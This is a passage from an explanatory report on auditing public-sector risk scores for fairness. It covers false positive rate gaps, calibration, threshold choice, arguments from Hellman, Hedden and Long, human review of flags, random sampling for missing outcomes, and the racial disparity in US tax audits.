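Miscalibration can reverse the gap in false positive rates even when the likelihood ratio of the true risks is monotone. This would happen with A and B if the model gave a score of 20% to the 300 people in B whose risk is really 10%. At a threshold of 40%, the false positive rates would stay the same, with A's still higher at 12.7% against 3.6%. At a threshold of 20%, the model would wrongly flag 414 people in B instead of 144, raising B's false positive rate to 46.6%, above A's 32.2%. A calibration check would find the fault, because 20% of the people in A with a score of 20% have the problem but only 13% of those in B do.

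*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) describes how miscalibration and unequal errors offset each other. The identity applies to scores that are calibrated for the whole population, though not necessarily for each group. It adds two weighted gaps between the groups: the gap in outcomes among people with the same score, and the gap in average scores among people with the same outcome. The sum equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the people with the problem and its share of the people without it.

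Group A makes up 62% of the people with the problem and 48% of those without it, so the sum is positive for A. When the score is calibrated in each group, the whole sum consists of higher average scores for A. If the score understates A's risk and overstates B's, miscalibration accounts for part of the sum and the gap in average scores shrinks. If the miscalibration is larger than the whole sum, the gap reverses, and people in B have higher scores on balance than people in A with the same outcome. A more accurate model reduces the sum itself.

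An agency can also reverse the gap in false positive rates by setting separate thresholds. In the simulation by Darapaneni and colleagues, lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% for the group with the lower false positive rate raised that rate from 9.3% to 26.9%, just above the other group's 26.7%. In the worked example, thresholds of 40% for A and 20% for B give false positive rates of 12.7% and 16.2%. Officials can create the same effect without a written rule, for instance by dismissing flags more readily for one group.

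Gaebler and Goel developed a test for such double standards. The test indicates that officials check one group on weaker suspicion if they check that group more often and find the problem less often when they do. Gaebler and Goel proved that this inference is correct if the likelihood ratio is monotone. They applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found evidence of pervasive discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

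C and D show why the condition matters. At a common threshold of 20%, the model flags 330 people in D, 27% of them correctly, and 260 in C, 38% of them correctly. The test would wrongly indicate that D faces a lower threshold. It would also identify the wrong group in one of Simoiu and colleagues' two constructed examples with red and blue drivers, which is possible only if the likelihood ratio in that example is not monotone.

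Finally, the population can change while the model and threshold stay the same. Camp extends Corbett-Davies and Goel's example, in which many low-risk Black defendants enter the courts and lower their group's false positive rate. If the county also arrested far fewer white residents for minor offences, the remaining white defendants would be riskier on average, and their false positive rate would rise. With a large enough change, white defendants would have the higher rate because of unfair policing of Black residents.

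Benefit caseloads can shift in a similar way when the rules change or a campaign brings in new claimants. If 2,500 people with a score of 5% joined group A, its false positive rate at a threshold of 40% would fall from 12.7% to 3.3%, just below B's 3.6%. At a threshold of 60%, A's rate would still be slightly higher than B's, at 1.0% against 0.9%. A test on last year's caseload may therefore be wrong about which group is wrongly flagged at the higher rate this year. When Amsterdam tried its welfare-fraud model on live applications, it found that the gap had reversed.

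### Systems that count matches

Some screening systems flag anyone who matches at least a set number of warning signs from a long list, rather than using a calibrated score. Pollanen (2025) analysed such systems in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* and found that the ratio between two groups' false positive rates can grow exponentially as the required number of matches rises.

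In Pollanen's example, a system checks the residents of two neighbourhoods, all of them innocent, against 100 attributes. Each attribute has a 0.5% chance of matching by coincidence in the lightly monitored neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the heavily monitored one, so residents average 0.5 and 2 matches respectively. Pollanen calculated the rates for a threshold of three matches, and the same formula gives the rates for other thresholds.

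| Matches required | Lightly monitored: false positive rate | Heavily monitored: false positive rate | Ratio | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.3% | 86.5% | 2.2 | 47 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 59.4% | 6.6 | 50 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 32.3% | 22 | 31 |
| 4 | 0.18% | 14.3% | 82 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.02% | 5.3% | 306 | 5 |

Each extra match required multiplies the ratio by three to four. The multiple approaches four, which is how many times more often an attribute matches in the heavily monitored neighbourhood. Pollanen's formal proof of exponential growth covers a somewhat different case, in which the heavily monitored group's average number of matches is at or above the threshold and the other group's average is below it.

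As the threshold rises, the difference between the groups' false positive rates eventually shrinks while the ratio between them grows sharply. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) also found that the gap in false positive rates shrank at higher thresholds in its tests, while the gap in false negative rates grew. An agency that reports only the difference could therefore make a very strict matching rule look nearly equal, even if almost everyone the rule wrongly flags comes from one neighbourhood.

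The result applies to rules that count many individually rare matches, such as a fraud checklist with hundreds of indicators, but not to every risk score. In the worked example, the ratio between A and B stops at 4.3 because nobody scores above 60%. Pollanen also assumes that one person's matches are independent of another's, and had no data from a working surveillance system. Pollanen illustrated the result by applying a matching rule to US census records. When the rule required eight matches, a subgroup with 2% of the people received 17% of the false alerts.

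The heavily monitored neighbourhood has the higher rate of wrongful flags however many matches the threshold requires. This is because the counts in this model follow a Poisson distribution, one of the families that Camp lists as having a monotone likelihood ratio.

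## Choosing which error the audit should limit

At a threshold of 40%, the example model wrongly flags a larger share of the honest people in group A and misses a larger share of the real cases in group B. Before calculating anything, an auditor should decide which of these errors the audit should limit. An agency that chooses after seeing the results can pick the measure that makes its model look fairest. Here it could report precision, which is 48% in A and 47% in B, and claim that the model treats the groups alike.

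### Who pays for each error

The choice starts with what happens to people after a flag, or for want of one.

| Use | Wrongful flag | Missed case |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit check | An honest claimant goes through an inspection | The public loses money, and the claimant may run up a larger debt |
| Child-welfare screening | Investigators visit a family without cause | A child stays in danger |
| Job counselling | An adviser spends time on someone who would have found work anyway | Someone who needed help goes without it |

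The same kind of error can do very different amounts of harm. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, compares airport searches with criminal trials. Airport staff search travellers on a slight suspicion, because a wrongful search causes some inconvenience and loss of privacy, while missing a terrorist can lead to deaths. Criminal courts require far stronger evidence, because society regards convicting an innocent person as much worse than letting a guilty one go. A benefit check can fall anywhere between the two. An official may glance at a file without the claimant knowing, or may ask for documents, visit the home or suspend a payment. The auditor should ask both claimants and the agency what a typical flag leads to and how long the effects last.

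When help is scarce, wrongly flagging one person can mean that another who needs help goes without it. Suppose each of group A's 200 flags gives someone a place on a training course. Of these places, 104 go to people who do not need the course, while 85 people who do need it miss out. The wrongful flags do little harm to the people who receive them, but they use up more than enough places for the 85 who missed out.

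Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for auditing risk models that began at the University of Chicago, includes a decision guide based on whether an intervention is punitive, such as an inspection or fine, or assistive, such as counselling. For punitive interventions, the guide directs the auditor to measures of wrongful flags. The choice among them depends on whose risk the auditor wants to compare.

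| Whose risk | Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | False positive share | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| People without the problem | False positive rate | 12.7% | 3.6% |
| People whom the model flags | Share of flags that are wrongful | 52% | 53% |

For an assistive intervention, an auditor following the guide compares missed cases, usually using the false negative rate. If a programme can reach only a small fraction of the people in need, the auditor instead compares the share of them whom the model flags. At a threshold of 60%, the model flags 26.5% of the people in need in A and 10.8% in B, so a person in need is about two and a half times as likely to get help in A. This difference is less obvious from the false negative rates, which are 73% in A and 89% in B.

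A tool with both uses, like Allegheny's, needs both kinds of measure. Choosing a measure does not settle whether a gap in it is unfair, and philosophers and statisticians disagree on that question.

### Error rates as a warning sign

Hellman argues that calibration helps officials decide what to believe, while fairness concerns what they do. In one of her examples, a doctor gives a baby rabies shots after a bat gets into the house, even though infection is very unlikely in the doctor's view, because untreated rabies kills. In another, a juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because the consequences of a mistake differ.

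Hellman therefore asks whether a model balances the two kinds of error the same way in each group. She proposes the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate as an indicator. At the 40% threshold, this ratio is 0.27 in group A (12.7%/47.0%) and 0.05 in group B (3.6%/74.8%), so the agency appears to mind wrongful flags less when they fall on members of A.

In the example, though, the agency values a correct flag at 1.5 and a wrongful one at −1 in both groups, and uses one threshold. Hellman concedes the point. A standard of proof sets the balance of errors for people with the same evidence against them, but error rates are calculated over everyone, including people with much more or much less evidence against them. If the police arrested the first hundred people they met on the street, courts applying the same standard of proof should release far more of them than if the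 police had arrested only strong suspects.

Hellman's more modest claim is that unequal ratios give an agency a reason to investigate. The data may be wrong about one group, as when arrest records reflect where the police patrol. The data may also be accurate but reflect past injustice. If Black pupils had worse schools and left early, a model that treats little schooling as a sign of risk treats them worse again because of that earlier unfairness. Hellman calls this compounding injustice, and thinks unequal ratios are most suspect when they affect groups with a history of mistreatment. A benefit agency has a similar problem if its inspectors used to concentrate on one neighbourhood, because its files will contain more proven errors from that area.

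An agency might answer that its checks also benefit the honest members of the group. The legal scholar Aziz Huq makes a similar argument about criminal justice. Because the victims of a crime often belong to the same racial group as the offender, he would weigh harms and benefits for the minority group as a whole. Hellman replies that a benefit to other members does not make up for unfairness to the people the model scores. Her reply fits checks on benefit claims well, because recovering public money does nothing for the claimant who went through a pointless inspection.

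### Coins, grades and the case for calibration

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden tests eleven proposed fairness criteria against a clearly fair predictor. People each receive a coin labelled with its probability of landing heads, then are randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor predicts heads if the labelled probability is above 50%.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
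|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The predictor makes more mistakes in Room 2 because the coins there are harder to predict, much as the model in the earlier example separated people less well in group D than in group C. It violates every criterion except calibration, even though the base rates are equal. Yet it doesn't treat anyone differently because of their room. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten criteria, including equal false positive rates and Hellman's ratio, is necessary for a prediction to be fair.

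Calibration passes this test, but that doesn't prove fairness requires it. Hedden gives a separate argument for calibration. If the same score corresponded to different risks in different groups, relying on it would amount to treating people differently because of their group. He also thinks a fair predictor probably has to meet further conditions.

Hedden's argument is convincing about predictions, but an audit also covers what the agency does with them, and he largely sets decisions aside. He allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that an agency may sometimes do better to change its thresholds, or conditions in society, than its algorithm. He also acknowledges that the rooms in his example differ from race or gender, because being in a room has no effect on anyone's coin. Being a migrant or a single parent can affect someone's income, housing and paperwork, and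 so their score.

The philosopher Robert Long argues against requiring equal false positive rates in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, using the example of a class with two discussion sections. In Section 1, 20 students deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in Section 2 the numbers are reversed. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the grader gives are correct. The grader gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 2 are mistakes, so 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A (10%) get the wrong grade. The grader gives 20 Bs in Section 2 and 4 are mistakes, so 4 of the 10 students who deserve an A (40%) get the wrong grade. Filbert, who deserved an A in Section 2 but got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as a student who deserved an A in Section 1.

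Long responds that being in Section 1 would not have helped Filbert, because the grader would have marked the same paper the same way, and that Filbert therefore has no complaint about how the grader treated his group. The same holds for an honest member of A with a score of 40%, because the model would also have flagged that person in B.

This reasoning keeps the person's paper, or score, fixed while changing the group, which is reasonable for discussion sections. But suppose a claimant has a high score because her income varies from month to month, and it varies because employers offer people of her background only irregular shifts. She does have a reason to wish she belonged to another group. Long could reply that her complaint is against the employers, but the agency would still have to decide how much of that disadvantage to pass on, which is the problem Hellman describes.

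Long's argument is strongest when a flag brings a benefit. Suppose the model in the example decides who gets help and the agency wants similar false positive rates. Keeping B's threshold at 40% and raising A's to 60% gives rates of 3.6% and 3.9%. The 120 members of A who score 40% then lose their help, although 48 of them need it, while the 40 members of B with the same score keep theirs. The group in greater need gets less help because the auditor chose a measure suited to inspections.

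Long also claims that a calibrated score always gives the group with the higher base rate the higher false positive rate. Groups C and D are a counterexample, but Filbert's case does not depend on this claim. Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. Where many innocent people in one community face detention, each further detention may do more damage than the last, and outsiders may come to think worse of everyone there. Either effect makes a wrongful flag in that community more harmful and could justify a higher threshold.

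### The same threshold for the same risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel defend basing decisions on a single threshold, applied to the most accurate risk estimates an agency can make. Their main objection to comparing error rates is that people far from the threshold affect those rates, a problem called infra-marginality.

In the earlier examples, low-risk newcomers to group A lowered its false positive rate. The table shows how 1,000 such newcomers, each with a score of 5%, affect other measures. Of these, 950 do not have the problem.

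| Group A, threshold of 40% | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People without the problem | 819 | 1,769 |
| Wrongful flags | 104 | 104 |
| False positive rate | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| False positive share | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| False negative rate | 47.0% | 58.4% |
| Precision | 48% | 48% |

The false positive rate falls by more than half, even though nobody is treated differently. Precision stays the same only because the newcomers all score below the threshold. If 100 people with a score of 60% joined the original group instead, precision would rise to 52%.

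Equalizing such rates can also harm people in every group. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimates the diabetes risk of 18,000 Americans. It draws on earlier research suggesting that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. If doctors apply that threshold to everyone, they miss 1.7% of the white patients who have diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of the Asian patients who do. They could bring both rates to 0.7% by screening white patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients above 2.5%. But then some white patients would be screened when it is not worthwhile for them, and some Asian patients who would benefit from screening would not get it.

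These are good reasons not to close a gap in error rates regardless of the consequences, but the gap is still meaningful. Before the newcomers arrived, an honest member of A was 3.5 times as likely to receive a wrongful flag as an honest member of B. The example shows that it would be a mistake to read the fall to 5.9% as an improvement. An auditor who compares two years can avoid that mistake by applying each year's threshold to the same caseload and reporting the number of wrongful flags next to the rate. The auditor should also leave out people whom the agency would never check, since including them lowers the rate without helping anyone.

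The equal-threshold rule rests on the assumption that a mistake harms everyone equally, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in harm could justify different thresholds. A suspended payment hurts a household without savings more than one that can wait for the money. If a wrongful flag does such a household 2 units of harm instead of 1, and a correct flag is still worth 1.5, the threshold rises from 40% to 57% (2/3.5). The agency should then not flag people in that position who score 40%, whichever group they belong to.

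A tight budget can also complicate the rule. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city that has $10,000 for rides to court and whose Black residents live farther from the courthouse. Spending the money where it prevents the most missed hearings gets 730 more people to court, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides gets 710 more people to court. They see no single correct choice between the two. Accepting 20 fewer appearances for a more equal split would be defensible, but a rule that only maximizes total benefit would never allow it.

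### What a calibrated score can hide

Calibration by group is worth checking. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time and men with the same score more than 60%, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel. A judge who relied on the score would have treated women as more dangerous than they were. But a score can pass this check and still serve people badly because of what it predicts or how little it distinguishes between them.

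A calibration check compares scores with recorded outcomes, which may not be the outcomes the agency cares about. As Long notes, COMPAS can be calibrated for new arrests and still overstate reoffending in a group that the police arrest more readily. A child-welfare tool that predicts removals from home can have the same fault, since a removal is an official decision as well as a sign of danger. A model widely used in American health care predicted spending instead of illness, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. When a benefits model is built to find overpayments, flagging a claimant who was overpaid after misreading a form counts as correct. If the agency presents its flags as suspected fraud, more of them are wrong than its audit shows.

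Scores can also be too coarse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and bases its risk estimates on postcode alone. If Black and white applicants within each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank turns away creditworthy people because of where they live. An agency can produce the same result without ill will when it has poor records for one group.

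Suppose the model in the example cannot tell apart two sets of 80 people in group A, one with a risk of 20% and the other with a risk of 60%, so it gives all 160 a score of 40%. The score is still calibrated, because 64 of the 160, or 40%, have the problem. But at a threshold of 40%, the model also flags the 80 lower-risk people, 64 of whom are honest. Wrongful flags in A rise from 104 to 168, and the false positive rate rises from 12.7% to 20.5%.

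In this case the false positive rate reveals a fault that the calibration check misses, but it will not always do so. If the model could not distinguish between people in A with risks of 20%, 40% and 60%, it would give all 400 a score of 34%. It would then flag nobody in A, so the group's false positive rate would be zero. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk estimates for Black defendants in a similar way and brought their false positive rate down to that of white defendants, but by then the estimates were barely better than guesses. An auditor should therefore also compare how well the score ranks people within each group, and ask which available information the developers left out.

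### Sharing out the wrongful checks

Agencies check claims for the public's benefit, so honest people who are checked bear a burden on the public's behalf. It seems fair to spread that burden evenly across groups, whatever causes the gap between them, and even if the audit finds no fault in the model. Amsterdam took this approach with its welfare-fraud model and compared groups by their false positive share.

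The agency can calculate this share from flagged cases alone, and it reflects how common wrongful checks are in a community as a whole. But infra-marginality affects it as it does the false positive rate. The false positive share fell by half when the 1,000 newcomers joined group A. It can also understate the risk to honest people where the problem is common. Suppose two groups of 1,000 each have 100 wrongful flags, a false positive share of 10%. If half of one group has the problem, 100 of its 500 honest members are wrongly flagged, or 20%. If a tenth of the other group has it, 100 of its 900 honest members are wrongly flagged, or 11%.

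For an oversight model, the false positive rate is therefore the better main measure, because it describes the risk to people harmed by wrongful checks. If the agency has no outcomes for the people it did not flag, it can use the false positive share instead, as long as the problem is fairly rare in every group. For a support model, the main measure should be the false negative rate or the share of people in need whom the model finds. If the gap between groups is large, the auditor should examine the threshold, the calibration, the target and the detail of the scores. Even if all of these are sound, the gap may be more than the agency can justify. The agency can then reduce the harm from each mistake as well as the number of mistakes. Hellman, following the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, notes that a higher false positive rate matters less if a high score brings services instead of detention.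 Similarly, a benefit agency might make a phone call before a home visit.

### When an official makes the decision

If a wrongful flag leads straight to an inspection, it harms the claimant even when the inspector finds that they did nothing wrong, because they have already been through the inspection. Agencies often say that wrongful flags do no harm because a human makes the final decision, but an official can prevent this harm only by dismissing the flag before the inspection begins.

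The best evidence on whether officials do so comes from child welfare. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided which of 207 reports to investigate. A random subset of the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each report, which they were supposed to open only after discussing the report. When the score agreed with their judgment, these teams moved on. When it contradicted them, they usually explained it away, for instance by saying the tool gave too much weight to a family's history. They found scores in the middle of the range useless.

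The scores and the decisions were not significantly associated. A score changed the outcome in only two cases. The teams had planned to take no further action on either report, but decided to look further after seeing scores of 16 and 20. No team dropped an investigation because of a low score.

This gives the official defence some support, since most of the tool's errors in Douglas County probably changed nothing. But when staff disregard scores, they also disregard correct warnings, so an agency cannot claim both that its model improves decisions and that the model's mistakes never affect anyone. There were only two reversals, but they also suggest that a high score is more likely to add scrutiny than a low score is to remove it. The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers would study them.

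Scores made more difference in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial there with 4,752 referrals. When supervisors saw the score, foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial gaps widened. These results support using the tool, but they weaken the defence, because a score that influences decisions can also do so when it wrongly rates a family as highest risk.

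The direction of the effect also varies. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) compared 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting risk-scoring tools reduced confirmed cases of maltreatment by about 1%. The reduction was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Hispanic and Black children. Decisions can also depend on which worker handles the case. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that senior workers at one child abuse hotline were far more likely to send a referral for investigation, even at the same score.

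These findings may not carry over to benefit fraud. A child-welfare worker has a new allegation to weigh against the score, whereas a benefit inspector may have a file only because the model selected it. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) warns that fraud examiners can rely too heavily on a risk score or look for the kinds of fraud they already know. An agency that relies on human review should therefore show what its own reviewers do.

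Even careful review can leave the relative gap between groups unchanged or widen it. Suppose officials dismiss half of the wrongful flags in both A and B before any check. That leaves 52 wrongful checks in A and 16 in B, so the rates fall to 6.3% and 1.8%, but an honest member of A is still 3.5 times as likely to face a check. If officials dismiss half of B's wrongful flags but only a quarter of A's, 78 remain in A. Both groups still fare better than they would without review, but the ratio rises to 5.3. To detect this, the auditor needs a record of every dismissed flag, with the person's group and the reason for dismissal.

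## Collecting outcomes for people the model did not flag

An agency learns the true outcome only for people it investigates, most of whom the model flagged, so it cannot calculate the error rates from ordinary casework. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. An auditor also needs accurate findings and a record of which group each person belongs to, and agencies often lack both.

### What flagged cases leave open

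Suppose the model flags 200 of the 1,000 people in group A at a threshold of 40%. The agency checks all 200, finds the problem in 96 of them, and checks none of the other 800. The table shows the error rates for several possible numbers of missed cases, including the true number, 85.

| Unflagged people with the problem | Base rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 11.5% | 0% |
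| 85 | 18.1% | 12.7% | 47.0% |
| 200 | 29.6% | 14.8% | 67.6% |
| 400 | 49.6% | 20.6% | 80.6% |

The casework is consistent with every row of the table, so the false negative rate could be almost anything. The false positive rate is at least 11.5%, and it stays below 15% unless more than a quarter of the unflagged people have the problem. An auditor with a rough idea of the base rate can therefore estimate the false positive rate fairly well, and this is the main measure for a fraud model. For a model that allocates help, the main measure is the false negative rate, which is unknown until somebody collects outcomes for people the model did not flag.

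Even for flagged people, outcomes can be hard to interpret when a flag leads to help. If a job seeker gets counselling and then finds work, the agency cannot tell whether that person would have found work anyway. Counting all such people as wrongly flagged would make the model look inaccurate when the counselling had worked.

### Adding a random sample

A random sample supplies the missing base rate. Suppose group A has 100,000 people in the same proportions as before, so the model flags 20,000, of whom 9,600 have the problem and 10,400 do not. The agency draws 500 people at random from the whole group, flagged or not, and finds the problem in 90 of them. The auditor can then work out both error rates:

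1. The base rate is 90/500, or 18%, so about 18,000 people have the problem and 82,000 do not.
2. The false positive rate is 10,400/82,000, or 12.7%.
3. The model missed about 18,000 − 9,600 = 8,400 people, so the false negative rate is 8,400/18,000, or 46.7%.

The 95% margin of error for a base rate *p* from *n* random checks is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 500 checks find a base rate of 18%, the margin is 3.4 points, so the true base rate is probably between 14.6% and 21.4%. Across that range, the false positive rate varies from 12.2% to 13.2%, which is precise enough for most purposes, but the false negative rate varies from 34% to 55%.

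If the agency has already checked everyone the model flagged, it can estimate the false negative rate more precisely with the same effort by sampling only unflagged people. For example, if it checks 500 of these 80,000 people and finds the problem in 53, the range for the rate narrows to between 40% and 53%.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. A margin of one point would need about 5,700 checks. The 12,000 random checks behind the French Caf model would give a margin of 0.7 points if they were a simple random sample. Each group also has its own margin. A group that makes up 5% of the caseload would contribute only about 25 people to a general sample of 500, so its base rate would have a margin of 15 points. The agency should therefore sample small groups more heavily.

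Agencies often check only some of the flagged people and a different proportion of the others. The auditor then has to weight each checked case by the number of people it represents, which is the size of its group (flagged or unflagged) divided by the number checked in that group.

| Group A | Checked | With the problem | Without it | Weight | Estimated with the problem | Estimated without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
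| Flagged (20,000) | 400 | 192 | 208 | 50 | 9,600 | 10,400 |
| Not flagged (80,000) | 800 | 85 | 715 | 100 | 8,500 | 71,500 |
| Total | 1,200 | 277 | 923 | | 18,100 | 81,900 |

With the weights, the false positive rate is 10,400/81,900, or 12.7%. Without them, it would appear to be 208/923, or 22.5%, because the sample contains too many flagged people. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained a Swedish file that needs the same care because it combines 1,047 random cases with 5,082 that a model selected.

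Random cases must also go through the same check as flagged ones. An inspector who knows that the model flagged a file may search it harder. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions sends caseworkers a random selection of cases that its advances model did not score as high-risk, without telling them which ones were chosen at random.

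The main objection to random checks is that most fall on honest people. At a base rate of 18%, 500 checks put about 410 such people through an inspection just to produce a statistic. An agency can reduce the burden by continuing payments during the check and using records it already holds, although a lighter check will miss some errors. In health care, a survey can sometimes replace official checks. The diabetes example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues uses a national survey that combines interviews with laboratory data, so it includes people with diabetes whom a screening model would have missed.

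### When the recorded outcome is wrong

A random sample doesn't help if the findings are wrong. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) describes this problem at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). When taxpayers don't answer its letters, or give an insufficient answer, the IRS closes the audit against them and counts it as one that found an error. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are more likely not to respond. Because the agency plans new audits partly from past results, it may keep selecting the kinds of returns whose filers don't reply.

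This kind of label error can hide a gap between groups. Suppose 21 of the 104 people wrongly flagged in group A do not answer, and the agency records them as having the problem. Group A's precision then appears to be 58.5% instead of 48%, and its false positive rate 10.4% instead of 12.7%. If everyone in group B answers, the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates appears to be 2.9 instead of 3.5, so the audit looks better because members of A had more trouble with the letters.

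GAO recommended that the IRS calculate the share of audits that find nothing both with and without these unanswered cases. Any auditor can do the same. It is also worth having a second inspector review some closed files without seeing the first finding or the person's group.

Agencies can also count mistakes as fraud. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency randomly sampled claims for a benefit that pays parents who stay home with a sick child, and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. It classed every claim with two or more wrong days as fraud, although nobody had investigated whether the parents meant to cheat. Lighthouse Reports found that this rule counts nearly a quarter of the claims with mistakes as fraud, while a four-day rule would count just over 6%. If the same proportions held for the 96 correct flags in group A, the model's precision for fraud would be about 12% under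 the two-day rule and 3% under the four-day rule.

Court outcomes are a stricter test. In 2022 the Swedish agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Convictions probably understate fraud because courts require strong proof, but they show that the agency's label is far from proof of an offence.

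Even accurate data may measure the wrong outcome. The IRS can look for people who claim too much in tax credits or underpay tax in any way. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024) that this choice reverses the racial gap in audits among claimants of one large credit.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

Many agencies do not record race, disability or other characteristics that an audit should cover. Where the law allows, they can ask people in a voluntary questionnaire, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose half of the honest, unflagged members of group A answer, but only a quarter of those wrongly flagged do, perhaps because the check has made them wary of the agency. The false positive rate among respondents would then be 6.8% instead of 12.7%. The agency can avoid this particular distortion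 by asking before any checks take place, and it should keep the answers away from caseworkers.

Another way is to link the agency's files to a census, a population register or another official source. This gives people's actual characteristics, but only for those whose records match. Researchers have linked US tax records to census answers on race for other purposes, but legal and institutional limits kept Elzayn and colleagues from doing so. They instead used names and addresses to match taxpayers to North Carolina's voter records, and found a unique match for 47%. People who have moved or never registered may be missing from the matched data, so Elzayn and colleagues reweighted the results to resemble the national population.

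An agency can also estimate a person's racial group from their name and address. For each group, the method multiplies the group's share of the population by how common the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood are within that group. Dividing each result by the total across all groups gives the probability that the person belongs to that group. The method assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated within a racial group, which is not quite true.

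Using these probabilities to estimate the gap between groups adds more error. Suppose an auditor knows the racial make-up of two neighbourhoods and the total number of audits in each, but not the numbers in the two middle rows.

| | Neighbourhood 1 | Neighbourhood 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 800 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Audits of Black residents | 28 | 6 |
| Audits of other residents | 3 | 8 |
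| All audits | 31 | 14 |

The true audit rates are 3.4% for Black residents and 1.1% for others, a gap of 2.3 points. One estimate counts each resident of neighbourhood 1 as 80% Black and each resident of neighbourhood 2 as 20% Black. It gives rates of 2.76% and 1.74%, a gap of only 1.0 point. This is too low because the estimate attributes some of the Black residents' audits to their neighbours. Another estimate extrapolates from the difference between the neighbourhoods. The audit rate is 1.7 points higher in neighbourhood 1, where the Black share is 60 points higher, which implies a gap of 2.8 points between a neighbourhood with no Black residents and one with only Black residents. This is too high because everyone in neighbourhood 1 faces more audits, whatever their race.

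Elzayn and colleagues prove that the true gap lies between two such estimates if two conditions hold. First, among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, Black taxpayers must be audited more often than others. Second, among taxpayers of the same race, audits must become more common as that probability rises. The North Carolina records supported both conditions for taxpayers as a whole, and data from six other states gave similar results. A fairness auditor who uses names and addresses to estimate group membership should publish both estimates and check the conditions on people whose group is known.

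An agency that cannot release personal data can run an outsider's test itself. In the tax study, Treasury economists carried out the steps that required names and addresses and gave the other researchers anonymised results. This access followed a 2021 executive order that told federal agencies to assess their effects on racial equity (Stanford HAI, 2023). The agency still controls what outsiders can see. Lighthouse Reports could not test the Swedish model on women of foreign background because the data came in separate files for sex, income, education, country of birth and foreign background, which could not be merged. An auditor should therefore specify which combinations of characteristics to test before the agency runs the test.

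### Racial disparity in US tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues examined 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. They estimated that Black taxpayers were between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The upper estimate of the gap was 1.34 percentage points. The researchers found comparable results for four other years between 2010 and 2018.

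Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. It doesn't know taxpayers' race and selects most of these returns automatically, so the researchers looked for the cause in the selection system.

The researchers could not use ordinary audits to tell whether Black claimants underpaid more, because the IRS had chosen those returns for their apparent risk. They instead used research audits, for which the IRS selects returns at random, sampling some types at higher rates, and examines nearly every line. They pooled 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 and weighted them to represent all taxpayers.

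Combining ordinary and random audits let the researchers compare audit rates among people who had underpaid by similar amounts. For example, suppose 20% of a group's ordinary audits find underpayments of a certain size, but the random audits show that only 10% of the group underpays by that much. If 3% of the whole group is audited, then 6% of the people who underpaid by that amount are audited (3% × 20%/10%). Black claimants were audited at a higher rate than other claimants at every level of underpayment. The lowest level was less than a dollar, so honest Black claimants were also more likely to be audited than other honest claimants.

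The researchers then treated the randomly audited claimants as a population and simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of them, the share of claimants the IRS actually audited. They ranked returns by total underpayment or by overclaimed credits alone, once using the true amounts, which nobody knows before an audit, and once using a model's predictions. The table gives the lower estimates of the racial gap.

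| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underpayment found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
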